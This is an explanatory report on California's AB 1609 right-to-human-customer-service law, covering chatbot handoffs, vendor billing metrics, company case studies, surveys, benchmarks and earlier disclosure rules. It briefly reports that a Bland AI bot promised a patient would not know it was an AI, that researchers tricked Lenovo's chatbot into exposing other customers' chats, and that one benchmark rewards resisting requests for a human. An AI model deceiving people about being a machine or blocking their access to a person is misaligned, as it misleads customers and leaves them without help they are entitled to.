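# California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609)

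## How automated customer service works and how customers get stuck in it

California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (Assembly Bill 1609) requires businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally to let their California customers reach a person. The governor signed it on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to set an appointment within one business day. The business also may not present a chatbot as human. The signed text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), does not ban chatbots or require a person to answer first, so companies can still have software answer every chat and phone call, provided that customers can ask for a person.

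In the Act a "customer service agent" is always a human being, although software companies now sell chatbots under the name "AI agents".

### Menus, keywords and language models

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), the oldest documented chatbot, often fell into recursive loops of dialogue, a problem customers complain of today. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a bill analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes ELIZA's loops and sorts chatbots into menu-based, rule-based and AI-driven ones. To see how these differ, suppose a customer finds a $90 charge for a subscription they cancelled a month ago.

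A menu-based chatbot walks the customer through a decision tree. Menus work well for common problems that the company foresaw. But a customer who wants to dispute a charge might tap "Billing" and see only "View my bill", "Change my card" and "Understand a charge". The last looks closest, but it leads to a page on how to read a statement. There is no button for "I don't owe this" because nobody at the company wrote one. Phone menus have the same limit.

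A rule-based chatbot searches the customer's typed message for keywords and returns a stored reply. If a customer writes "You charged me after I cancelled", the program finds the word "cancelled" and sends instructions for cancelling a subscription. If the customer then tries "wrong charge", it sends the billing page. The program cannot work out how the charge and the cancellation are related.

A chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language, will usually get that far. What happens next depends on the software around the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in commercial use. The model first labels the message by subject and rewrites it as a search query. Ordinary software then searches a library of stored answers by keyword and by meaning, and ranks up to 50 candidates.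 Meanwhile, other software reads the account details it has permission to see and checks them against the company's rules. In this example, that check might show that the subscription ended before the charge. The model receives all of this and either gives a stored answer, asks the customer a question, or hands the conversation to a person.

So the customer with the $90 charge gets a fluent, relevant reply but may still not get the money back, because understanding the question better doesn't help if the library has no answer for this case. Reviewers who checked a sample of the system's conversations after launch found fault with about one in ten. Some newer systems can also carry out the remedy themselves. Alibaba built one in 2024 for its shopping site Taobao, but at first gave it only standardized problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026)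 report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

The Act defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language and gives adaptive, human-like responses. This clearly includes chatbots built on language models and excludes simple menus. The distinction matters for the rule against posing as human, but the right to ask for a person also covers menus and phone lines.

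### What happens when a customer asks for a person

A handoff is the transfer of a customer from an automated system to a human agent. It can fail at any of four steps: the customer asks for an agent, the system recognizes the request, the customer joins a queue, and an agent picks up.

Customers can have trouble asking for a person when the menu has no button for it, or when a phone system recognizes "representative" but may not recognize "can I talk to somebody". Even a request in the expected words may not lead to a transfer. According to Microsoft's instructions for Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build chatbots, a message such as "talk to agent" triggers a built-in routine named "Escalate". The routine also handles messages the chatbot can't interpret, and companies can mark certain topics as always needing a person. But in a chatbot created in Copilot Studio itself, "Escalate"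 only displays a simple message by default. Unless the company adds the transfer step and connects the software its human agents use, the chatbot recognizes the request but doesn't transfer the customer. Chatbots that start from Microsoft's separate customer service product already include the transfer step.

Other systems treat the request as one signal among several. In the workflow that Wu and colleagues describe, the language model can propose a handoff, but fixed rules and running counts determine whether it happens, and a keyword in a single message is not enough to trigger it. This makes some sense because people type "agent" for many reasons, and many of their questions have quick answers. But a customer who does want a person may get another automated reply to the first request.

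Developers don't agree on how a chatbot should respond when a customer asks for a human. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, includes a test for whether a chatbot's reply has connected the user with a human. A live transfer passes, and so does a support ticket that a human specialist will handle. A phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page fails, because the customer still has to contact someone. *XYEval* (2026), which tests whether AI systems give in to misguided demands, treats a transfer as giving in. In one of its examples, an airline passenger wants compensation for a flight that has already landed. The chatbot correctly refuses, the passenger angrily demands a supervisor, and the chatbot transfers the call. A supervisor bound by the same policy would presumably refuse as well, but a developer who tuned a chatbot to score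 well on examples like this would be teaching it to resist requests for a human, which the Act protects.

Once the system accepts the request, the customer waits for an agent. In Microsoft's design, the chatbot passes along the last topic, the customer's recent phrases and the language of the chat, which the receiving software can use to choose an agent. If the chatbot filed the $90 charge under "cancellations", the customer may wait 20 minutes for someone who can't approve refunds, and then wait again. The Act deals separately with the wait for a first connection and with hold time, which is any waiting after that. Calls also drop, which puts the customer back at the first menu. In a statement to the committees, Rick Chavez Zbur, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, complained of systems that "disconnect calls without resolution".

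The last step is the pickup, when it matters how much the agent already knows. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026) uses the industry's terms "warm transfer", in which whoever hands over the customer first explains the problem to the next person, and "cold transfer", in which the customer arrives without an introduction and has to start over. The customers surveyed preferred warm transfers even if they had to wait longer, but chatbots typically can't make them. Some products have narrowed this gap by giving the agent the full history or a summary of it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) lists such tools from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, but notes that none of them checks whether the agent has understood the information. Workers on Taobao averaged three chats at a time, and an agent with several chats open may find it quicker to ask the customer to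 explain again.

A handoff can also come too late. In August 2024, Alibaba tested its system on 647 customer service workers, about half of whom supervised the AI and took over chats when needed. Wang and colleagues found that when a monitoring program called in a worker because the AI couldn't handle the problem, customers ended up about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout. When it called in a worker because the customer had become frustrated, the chats went much worse. Workers replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions, and more customers came back with the same problem. These handoffs tended to come late, and the researchers suspect that workers saw little chance of saving the chat. The experiment assigned workers at random but did not randomize when handoffs happened, so the angriest customers may also have had the hardest problems. But chats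 in which a supervisor stepped in early, unprompted, turned out better than those where the frustration alarm came first, which fits the idea that timing mattered. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) likewise recommends that the system start the handoff itself, before the customer has to ask repeatedly.

A loop forms when a failure at one step returns the customer to an earlier one. The customer with the $90 charge asks for a person and gets a link to the support page, where the same chatbot opens. In other cases, the chatbot gives a phone number where a recording recommends the website, or the chat times out in the queue and the next one starts with no record of the last. The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* prevents one common loop by limiting how many times the chatbot may ask for clarification. But it resets its counts when the subject changes, so a customer whose complaint drifts from "billing"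 to "subscriptions" could have to start asking for a person all over again. The Assembly committee's analysis uses the popular name for such loops, "chatbot purgatory", and warns that they do the most harm in sensitive or urgent matters such as health care, legal rights and disputed debts.

### Why a company may want few handoffs

Nobody has to design a loop on purpose. It's enough that each handoff costs money and that avoiding one looks like success.

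Most of the cost of human customer service is the agent's time. In Dada and colleagues' model, a chatbot has a fixed development cost and can then take a practically unlimited number of requests, while a company pays its live agents by the hour. An average chat on Taobao took about four minutes of a worker's active attention, and the site handled up to a million chats on its busiest days. At that rate, a million chats would need some 69,000 hours of human attention in a single day. Companies that rent a chatbot pay a small fee for each success. Intercom, for example, charges 99 cents when its chatbot, Fin, resolves a conversation. If an American chat needed as much attention as one on Taobao, an agent earning more than about $14.40 an hour would cost more than that per chat, before counting training, supervision or idle time.

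According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts a conversation as a "resolution" if the customer says the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution" and bills for it, even if the customer left in frustration. It generally charges nothing when a customer asks for a person and Fin hands over. But a company can set Fin to collect information before the handoff, and if a customer who has already received an answer asks for a person and then gives up at that stage, the conversation still counts as resolved. Fin hands over by default when it detects frustration, and Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. A customer who gives up and phones instead, though, is recorded the same way as one who left satisfied.

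Since May 2026, Zendesk, another large supplier, has separated "verified" resolutions, where there is some sign that the outcome was complete and satisfactory, from "contained" ones, where the chatbot dealt with a request without a human. It bills only for verified resolutions, so it has less to gain than Intercom when customers go silent. The success rate on its clients' dashboards now includes both types, according to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If 40 of 100 conversations are verified, 20 are contained, and the other 40 went to a person or involved no real automation, the old formula gives a success rate of 40 percent and the new one gives 60 percent, with no change in what happened to any customer. A manager whose bonus depends on that rate has a reason to make the button for a human agent hard to find.

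Chatbots do not necessarily make service worse. In some scenarios that Dada and colleagues modeled mathematically, adding a chatbot left the number of live agents unchanged and let them spend longer on each customer, so quality rose. The model assumes that customers can see how good the service is and go elsewhere, but people tied to a company by a contract or a disputed bill have less freedom to do so. *Agentic Metacognition* also blames a misreading of handoffs, saying that many in the industry take a high handoff rate as proof that the AI has failed, when a prompt handoff may show that it can detect its limits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Customer service chatbots* (2026), says that a chatbot saves the company money but frustrates the customer and wastes their time, sometimes over a problem that a person could have settled in five minutes.

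### How a California bill becomes law, and who can enforce it

California's legislature has two houses, the Assembly and the Senate. A bill begins in one of them, where committees on its subject hold hearings and may propose amendments. A bill that affects the state's finances also goes to an Appropriations committee. Then the whole house votes. According to the California State Capitol Museum, an ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. The second house repeats the process, and if it amends the bill, the first house has to vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. If the first house refuses, three members from each house try to write a compromise.

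The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The governor has 12 days to decide in the first year of a two-year session and 30 in the second, according to Disability Rights California's *How a Bill Becomes a Law*. A new law normally takes effect on the following January 1, according to the museum's chart, *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

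The Assembly passed AB 1609 on May 27, 2026. The Senate amended it, and the Assembly accepted the amendments on August 31 by 58 votes to 18. The bill reached the governor on September 14. Committee staff write a new analysis for each hearing, so the April and June analyses describe earlier versions that differ from the signed text, which is the law.

The customer with the $90 charge can report the company to a public prosecutor, a lawyer who works for the government, but cannot sue it under the Act. The Act expressly creates no private right of action, which is an individual's right to sue under a law, so only a public prosecutor can take a company to court under it. A company that breaks the Act can owe as much as $5,000 the first time and $10,000 each time after that. This is a civil penalty, so a court can impose it without a criminal conviction, and the money goes to the government rather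 than compensating the customer.

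## How companies moved customer service to AI and what customers found, 2023 to 2026

Companies began using language models to answer customers in 2023. California's lawmakers saw conflicting figures on how common this has become. In an April 2026 analysis, staff of the Assembly privacy committee wrote that most businesses rely on chatbots as their primary means of handling customers' concerns. Two months later, staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee cited a 2022 forecast by the research firm Gartner that chatbots would be the main customer service channel for about a quarter of organizations by 2027. The Assembly staff also estimated that in 2025, 80 percent of companies were either using customer service chatbots or planning to adopt them. That number comes from the blog of ChatMaxima, a chatbot vendor.

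Taobao still relies on tens of thousands of human agents, even with a chatbot answering every customer. The chatbot takes each customer first, and those it can't help can go on to a person, as Ni, Wang and colleagues report in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). In early 2024 the site was receiving about 400,000 requests a day for chats about returns, refunds and other problems after a purchase. The 5,940 human agents in the study made up 15.6 percent of Taobao's official agents, which puts the total at about 38,000.

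### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments. It started working with OpenAI in 2023 and stopped hiring customer service staff. In February 2024 it announced that its new chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the equivalent of 700 full-time workers, and would add $40 million to that year's profit (Fortune, 2024). According to company figures in CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off*, in its first month the chatbot held 2.3 million conversations in 23 markets, customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent.

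Klarna reported all of these numbers itself. The drop from 11 minutes to two could mean faster answers, but chats also get shorter when customers give up. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the chatbot solved problems, though it doesn't show what happened to customers who never came back.

Klarna's savings were about as large as it had predicted. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company said that the chatbot had saved $39 million in 2024 while doing the work of more than 800 people, or roughly $49,000 per worker's workload. The Information called the savings "pitifully small" for a company that had talked so loudly about AI. They were also small relative to Klarna's revenue, which passed $823 million in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

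By then Klarna had reversed part of its move to AI. Service quality declined and customers grew dissatisfied, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*, and in May 2025 the company said it had gone back to hiring human agents. City AM's *Klarna’s AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO* mentions only two extra hires in Sweden, who were to take the more complex cases. The chatbot continued to handle the rest, and its workload had grown since 2024.

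In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would eliminate 45 call center jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union said calls were increasing. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologized, conceding that it had been wrong to think it didn't need the jobs, but it kept the bot.

### What customers told pollsters

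Lawmakers relied mostly on surveys. The Assembly staff cited survey results from a white paper by the polling company Ipsos. In it, 35 percent of respondents said chatbots solve their problems effectively, 85 percent said they usually need a human to solve the problem, 77 percent called chatbots frustrating, and 88 percent preferred to talk to a person. The staff did not give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, and they dated the paper to 2024 in their text but to April 2025 in a footnote.

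If the same people answered every question, at least a fifth of them said both that chatbots solve their problems effectively and that they usually need a human. They were probably agreeing or disagreeing with general statements rather than reporting how their last chat ended. The 88 percent who prefer a human agent don't necessarily get better results from one.

The Senate staff cited a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress, which they took from the trade publication CX Today. In the poll, 70 percent of Americans considered it "frustrating" to deal with automated phone systems instead of live representatives. That result covers automated phone systems of every kind, including the push-button menus companies used for decades before language models, so it supports a right to reach a person better than it supports a complaint about AI.

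Their other survey came from an August 2024 Forbes article by Ori Faran, whose own company had questioned 594 consumers. In it, 81 percent said they would rather wait a minute or more for a live person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of that 81 percent, 12 percent would wait more than five minutes and another 16 percent would wait 11 minutes or more, which together is about 23 percent of everyone surveyed. The Act gives companies 15 minutes, which is longer than most of these consumers said they would wait. In the same survey, 57 percent said the top reason companies use AI assistants is to save money or eliminate jobs.

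Nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, about four times the rate for AI in general, according to a later Qualtrics report described in *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026). Qualtrics sells software for measuring customers' experiences, so it gains when companies worry about them. The figure still implies that more than four in five users got some benefit, which looks milder than the Ipsos results. Both results can be true, because a chatbot can save a customer some searching and still leave the problem for a person to solve.

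The difficulty of the problem seems to affect customers' ratings more than anything else. Bain & Company's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) uses Net Promoter Scores from the consulting firm's own commercial database on American bank and telecom customers. The score is the percentage of customers who are enthusiastic about a company minus the percentage who are critical of it, so it can fall below zero. Simple requests that customers made online or in an app, such as ordering checks, generally scored between 40 and 50. Complex ones, such as disputing a fee, scored far lower, sometimes zero or below.

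Bain's explanation is that customers won't accept a refusal from a machine. A customer with a hopeless fee dispute may argue with an agent, then with a supervisor, and finally move on, but the same refusal from a chatbot feels less legitimate, so the customer looks for a human to argue with. This is plausible and would explain why a customer might want a person who can't do any more than the chatbot, but Bain did not test it. Chatbots also handle complex requests worst, and that alone would lower the scores.

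### What happened in real chats

Two large field studies measured how AI affects customer service. In both, a human agent talked to the customer while AI made suggestions that only the agent could see. Customers who use the Act to reach a person will often get an agent with such a tool, so the studies show a good deal about the service those customers may receive, but little about chatbots working alone.

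Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 agents who gave technical support to businesses. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour and that fewer of them quit. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most. The most skilled and experienced gained little, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). A likely reason is that the software had picked up the best agents' habits and passed them on to the others. Ni and colleagues note that customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved hardly changed on average.

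Ni and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on Taobao from January 23 to February 19, 2024, with 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and then a solution. These agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. The other 3,045 agents worked as before.

Agents who had the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 percent faster, or about three seconds, and finished the whole chat 1.1 percent faster, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Their average rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. These effects are small partly because agents used a suggestion in fewer than a third of their chats, and 18 percent of agents never used one. The researchers estimated that actually using the assistant raised ratings by 0.184 points and shortened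 chats by 4.1 percent, roughly four times the effect of just having it.

But the assistant made no measurable difference to how often customers came back with the same problem. Across the study, 38 percent of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days. Agents with the assistant replied faster and did more of the talking, while customers typed less and uploaded fewer pictures. Customers apparently liked this and gave these chats higher ratings, even though the assistant solved no more of their problems. Only about 15 percent of chats received a rating, so satisfaction scores are a weak guide to whether service works.

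Of the customers who reached a human agent, 38 percent needed to make contact again, so a right to reach a person does not guarantee that a customer's problem will be solved. A limit on waiting time does not address this, and one proposal in the debate over AB 1609 was to regulate whether problems are resolved instead of how long customers wait.

The assistant did harm in one group, the fifth of agents whom customers had rated highest before the experiment. Their ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Those who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, answered more slowly when they returned, and had more customers contact Taobao again within ten minutes. The researchers think the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served these agents well. All of them were fairly new, so the result may not apply to experienced agents.

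Wang and colleagues found that some handoffs on the same site went much better than others. Together, the two findings suggest that how humans and AI work together matters more than how service is split between them. Both experiments took place in 2024 on one Chinese shopping site with fairly standard procedures, and today's models are much stronger.

### Altman's claim and the test scores

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had already taken over customer support. He said that a customer now calls once and an AI answers, with no phone tree or transfers, and that the AI can do everything the company's human agents could. He also said, "It does not make mistakes." The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the speech and added that customers did not seem to agree. Tests, unlike customers' opinions, can at least partly settle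 whether the AI makes mistakes.

The company Sierra launched the most widely used tests, τ-bench (tau-bench), in June 2024. A language model plays a customer with written instructions, such as to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct the delivery address. The AI under test talks to this customer, looks up the order and makes changes in the store's database, and it must follow the store's written policy. A program then checks whether the final database is correct, so an AI that exchanges the wrong puzzle fails even if it was pleasant to the customer.

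The best models now score about 99 percent on the telecom version, in which the AI must also talk customers through steps on their own phones, according to the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. That test had become too easy to tell leading models apart, and in June 2026 the firm replaced it with a harder one in its overall ranking (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

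The harder test is set in a bank, where the AI has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 interconnected documents and then make the right changes to the customer's account. When *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in March, the best models completed about 25.5 percent of the tasks. They struggled to find the right documents and to reason correctly about the bank's policies, and they often failed on a second or third attempt at a task they had completed once. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is now 51.3 percent, by Qwen3.8 Max, with two other models less than a point behind. Some of the increase may be due to corrections that Artificial Analysis adopted in August, when it switched to newer versions of the tasks and a better grading program, but it described the whole update's effect on its overall scores as small.

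Altman was talking about phone calls, where the results were worse. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) tested voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. The systems completed between 31 and 51 percent with clear audio and American accents, and between 26 and 38 percent with background noise, a range of accents and customers who interrupted. GPT-5, a text model, completed 85 percent. Many voice failures start with a small error. For example, the system mishears a name, can't verify the caller, and then gets the spelling wrong too. In one test, a caller muttered "give me a moment" to someone else in the room, and the AI stopped mid-sentence to reply.

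Accents reduced performance the most, though not in every system. xAI's system lost 38 percent of its performance and Google's lost almost none, so whether a customer with an accent gets served may depend on the company's supplier. The systems date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

Altman's description was wrong when he gave it and is still wrong for complicated work at a bank. It is now close to true for routine text-based tasks, though that was much less clear in 2025.

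Even a perfect score would not prove that an AI can serve real customers well, because real people behave differently from the simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) showed this by comparing human testers with 31 language models in the customer's role on 165 τ-bench tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, lists other faults in the original: it centers on English, some of its tasks have no valid solution, and its way of combining scores overstates some models' performance. Sierra, which developed the test, also builds and sells customer service AI, though it publishes the test's code for anyone to inspect.

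The scores have a more serious gap for the purposes of the Act. They depend on finishing the task, so they cannot show how long a customer would wait for a person or how much that person would already know when picking up. They also do not measure whether customers accept a correct refusal. Security is a separate issue. In 2025 researchers tricked the computer maker Lenovo's customer service chatbot into giving them a way into other customers' live chats, according to the Assembly staff.

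### Jobs in call centers

Altman also predicted that some kinds of work, customer support in particular, would be "totally, totally gone". The Assembly committee's staff wrote that chatbots are rapidly replacing customer service workers, whose jobs often pay well and don't require a college degree. The union that sponsored the bill had raised the same fear. As evidence, the staff cited a 2025 Microsoft paper, which they said found customer service representatives to be among the workers "most likely to be automated by AI".

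*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. It sorted them into 332 work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries, taken from a government database of occupations. An activity counted toward an occupation's score only if it made up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot's use. How much it counted depended on how often Copilot completed the task, how much of the activity Copilot could cover and how important the activity is to the occupation. The group of clerks that includes customer service representatives scored 0.33, the third highest of all the groups. Media and communication workers scored highest, at 0.38.

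The score measures how much of an occupation's work overlaps with things people already do successfully with a chatbot. Half of the score reflects AI helping a person with a task, and half reflects AI performing the task itself. None of the data comes from call centers. The researchers warn that it "would be a mistake" to infer job losses from the scores. They give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Banks then opened more branches because each one cost less to run, and the number of tellers rose.

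If agents resolve 14 percent more issues per hour, as in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, a company with a fixed number of issues needs about 12 percent fewer hours of work. On Taobao, where access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1 percent, the equivalent saving is about 1 percent. A company might use either saving to cut its payroll or shorten queues. Klarna's chatbot handled as many chats as 800 workers would, which suggests that chatbots working alone can save far more, but only if customers don't return with the same problem.

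Klarna's headcount fell from 5,000 to 3,800, and the company expected further reductions, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). Those figures cover every department, so the number of customer service jobs lost is unclear. Tomlinson and colleagues describe the early evidence for the whole economy as mixed. Some analyses found that AI had little or no effect on earnings, hours and unemployment, while others found that companies were hiring fewer young workers in particular roles. A hiring freeze like Klarna's would fit the second finding, because it cuts jobs without layoffs.

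## Rules on bots and waiting times before the bill, 2018 to 2025

Before AB 1609, two kinds of rule applied to automated customer service: disclosure rules, which require a company to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and access rules, which require it to connect them to a person, sometimes within a set time. Customers stuck in a loop usually know they are talking to a chatbot, so a notice doesn't help them, while customers who mistake a chatbot for a person have no reason to ask for a human. AB 1609 combined the two duties in one law and applied them to large companies in most industries, whereas California's earlier access rules each covered a single industry.

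### Bots that pass for people

California passed a law on bots, SB 1001, in 2018, when legislators worried mainly about automated accounts that secretly promoted products or swayed voters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) describes an earlier version that would also have required online platforms to take reports of undisclosed bots, respond to them quickly and send the Attorney General regular figures. The legislature dropped those requirements. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), still defines an "online platform" as a site with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, but uses the term only in a clause that exempts platforms' service providers from any duty. The governor signed the bill on September 28, 2018, and it took effect in July 2019.

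SB 1001 is hard to break because it requires several kinds of intent. A company violates it only if it uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California and intends to mislead that person about the bot being artificial. The company must do this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, with the aim of encouraging a purchase or sale or influencing a vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

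If the chatbot that handles the $90 charge is called "Anna" and the customer thinks it is a person, SB 1001 probably doesn't apply. A company that refuses a refund isn't trying to sell anything, and the chatbot's statements about the refund policy may well be true. If the chatbot offers the customer half price to come back, the company is encouraging a sale, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that it meant to deceive the customer about both the chatbot's identity and the offer.

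The law also covers only bots on websites and in apps, so an artificial voice on a company's phone line seems to fall outside it. Two other rules cover artificial voices on the phone, but only on calls that a company makes. In California, a live human voice has to introduce an automatically dialed recording, ask for consent to play it and mention any artificial voice. Federal law generally requires prior consent for calls with AI-generated voices.

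SB 1001 has no penalty of its own either. A prosecutor would probably have to treat a violation as an unlawful business practice under the state's unfair competition law.

By 2025 many legislators thought SB 1001 too narrow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) says that older chatbots gave canned replies nobody could mistake for a human's, whereas companies now train chatbots to mirror human conversation. One of its examples is a customer service bot from Bland AI, which WIRED tested in 2024 with a mock call from a dermatology office. When the testers suggested that the patient might feel uncomfortable talking to an AI, the bot promised that the patient wouldn't know. SB 1001 would hardly have covered such a call, because it was made by phone and nothing was for sale.

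*Assembly Bill No. 410* (California Legislature, 2025), by Assembly member Lori Wilson, would have removed the intent requirement. Anyone using a bot that a reasonable person could believe is human would have had to make sure that it identified itself when it first communicated, answered truthfully when asked, and didn't try to mislead anyone about what it was. An early draft placed these duties on the bot, but amendments moved them to the person using it. Public prosecutors could have sought an injunction (a court order to stop) and $1,000 per violation.

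The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). It then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which warned in *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) of "unknown, potentially significant costs" to the courts from additional lawsuits. The committee held the bill on August 29, which ended its progress. Committees don't have to explain such decisions, so the cost of lawsuits is a likely but not certain reason.

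That October, the governor signed a different bill, SB 243, on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its disclosure rule, now *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, requires the operator to give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that they are talking to a human. The company's intent doesn't matter, so a prosecutor or user can make the case from the conversation itself.

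SB 243 excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). But AB 1609 borrowed heavily from it. The two define a chatbot in much the same words, and both depend on what a reasonable person would think. AB 1609 requires only that this person "is likely to be" misled, which may be slightly easier to prove. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains the move away from requiring intent by noting that a chatbot built on generative AI can deceive customers whether or not the business wants it to.

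Under SB 243, a user injured by a companion chatbot operator's violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. AB 1609 did not adopt this remedy, so a customer deceived by a bank's chatbot must rely on a public prosecutor to bring a case.

Two other states had rules that covered ordinary customer service. Maine's Chatbot Disclosure Act, in force since September 2025, requires businesses to tell consumers that they aren't dealing with a live human if a reasonable consumer couldn't tell the difference. This requirement is close to AB 1609's disclosure rule. The Maine act has a limited private right of action, through the state's unfair trade practices law.

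Utah, by contrast, narrowed a 2024 law in 2025 so that a company has to disclose its chatbot only when a consumer directly asks or when the interaction counts as "high-risk". The law is due to expire in July 2027. Outside high-risk interactions, it protects customers who suspect they are talking to a chatbot, but not those who are completely fooled, because they never think to ask. Maine's rule protects the fooled customers, and AB 410 would have protected both groups. AB 1609 comes close, because its flat ban on presenting a chatbot as human should cover a chatbot that says it is human when someone asks.

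None of these disclosure rules would get the $90 back, or even get the customer to someone who could consider it.

### How long regulated companies may keep Californians waiting

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private utilities, set waiting-time standards for phone companies long before anyone proposed a general right to reach a person. Its General Order 133-D requires live agents to answer 80 percent of calls each month within 60 seconds. That is much shorter than AB 1609's 15 minutes, but as the CPUC (2025) acknowledged, the order doesn't limit how many menus a caller must get through first or measure whether the agent solved the problem.

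The standard also sets no limit on the wait for one caller in five. If 1,000 people call in a month, 200 can wait two hours without the company missing the standard. AB 1609 sets a time limit for each request but requires only a good faith effort to meet it.

In June 2024 the commission's staff proposed to close some of these gaps. Their proposal would have kept the 60-second rule and also required a live agent to answer every call within five minutes. AT&T called a 100 percent standard arbitrary and unattainable. Verizon objected that it would need a separate process for Californians who called its national lines, a problem that AB 1609 now poses for many more companies. The Communications Workers of America, the union whose District 9 later sponsored AB 1609, joined two advocacy groups in asking that web chat customers also be able to reach a live representative quickly, without a long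 exchange with an automated system first.

The commission's draft decision contained a similar rule, which would have required any chatbot or automated system to offer a live representative within the first ten seconds. The commission deleted it after several carriers objected. General Order 133-E, which the commission adopted in September 2025, also omits the five-minute limit. It keeps the standard at 80 percent of calls answered within 60 seconds and excuses companies during disasters and emergencies.

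Still, 133-E is wider than its predecessor. It covers landlines and fixed internet phone service (internet calling tied to a home or business address) for providers with at least 5,000 lines. According to the CPUC's *General Order 133-E Background*, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as AB 1609, and 133-D applies until then. Companies must also keep a phone line open around the clock, accept customer service inquiries by mail and resolve billing questions within 90 days. *New California Service Quality Standards for VoIP Providers*, a summary by the Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group, adds that providers must offer web chat and may not let a chatbot replace a live representative's response. The commission's own list of requirements doesn't include this, so it is doubtful that the rule exists in that form. 133-E does not yet cover mobile phones. The commission postponed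 covering them because it lacked good data, and it opened a separate proceeding on them in February 2026.

The penalties changed more than the waiting times did. Under 133-D, a phone company pays no fine until it has missed a standard for three months in a row, and it can then ask to invest in its network instead of paying. AT&T did this for 2018 and 2019, with projects worth $11.8 million. The commission found that AT&T fixed fewer than half of its customers' outages on time between 2019 and 2023. That finding concerns repairs, not phone calls, but it suggests that a precise standard achieves little when the penalty for missing it is so small. 133-E removes both the three-month grace period and the investment option.

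Water companies have a tighter standard. The 2009 text of the CPUC's General Order 103-A applies to larger water utilities that use automated systems to distribute calls. During business hours, these utilities must connect at least 80 percent of customers who ask for a representative within 30 seconds of the request. As in AB 1609, time spent in the menus before the request doesn't count.

The water rule also says that no more than 5 percent of customers who ask for a representative may hang up before reaching one. A water company must count these customers as failures, whereas some chatbot suppliers treat a customer who leaves without a word as a success, and Intercom can bill for one. AB 1609 has no limit on abandoned calls, so a company whose customers give up after 14 minutes hasn't missed the time limit for any of them. The water rule has weaker consequences than the bill. If fewer than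 60 percent of callers get through in time over a quarter, the company has 30 days to send the commission an improvement plan.

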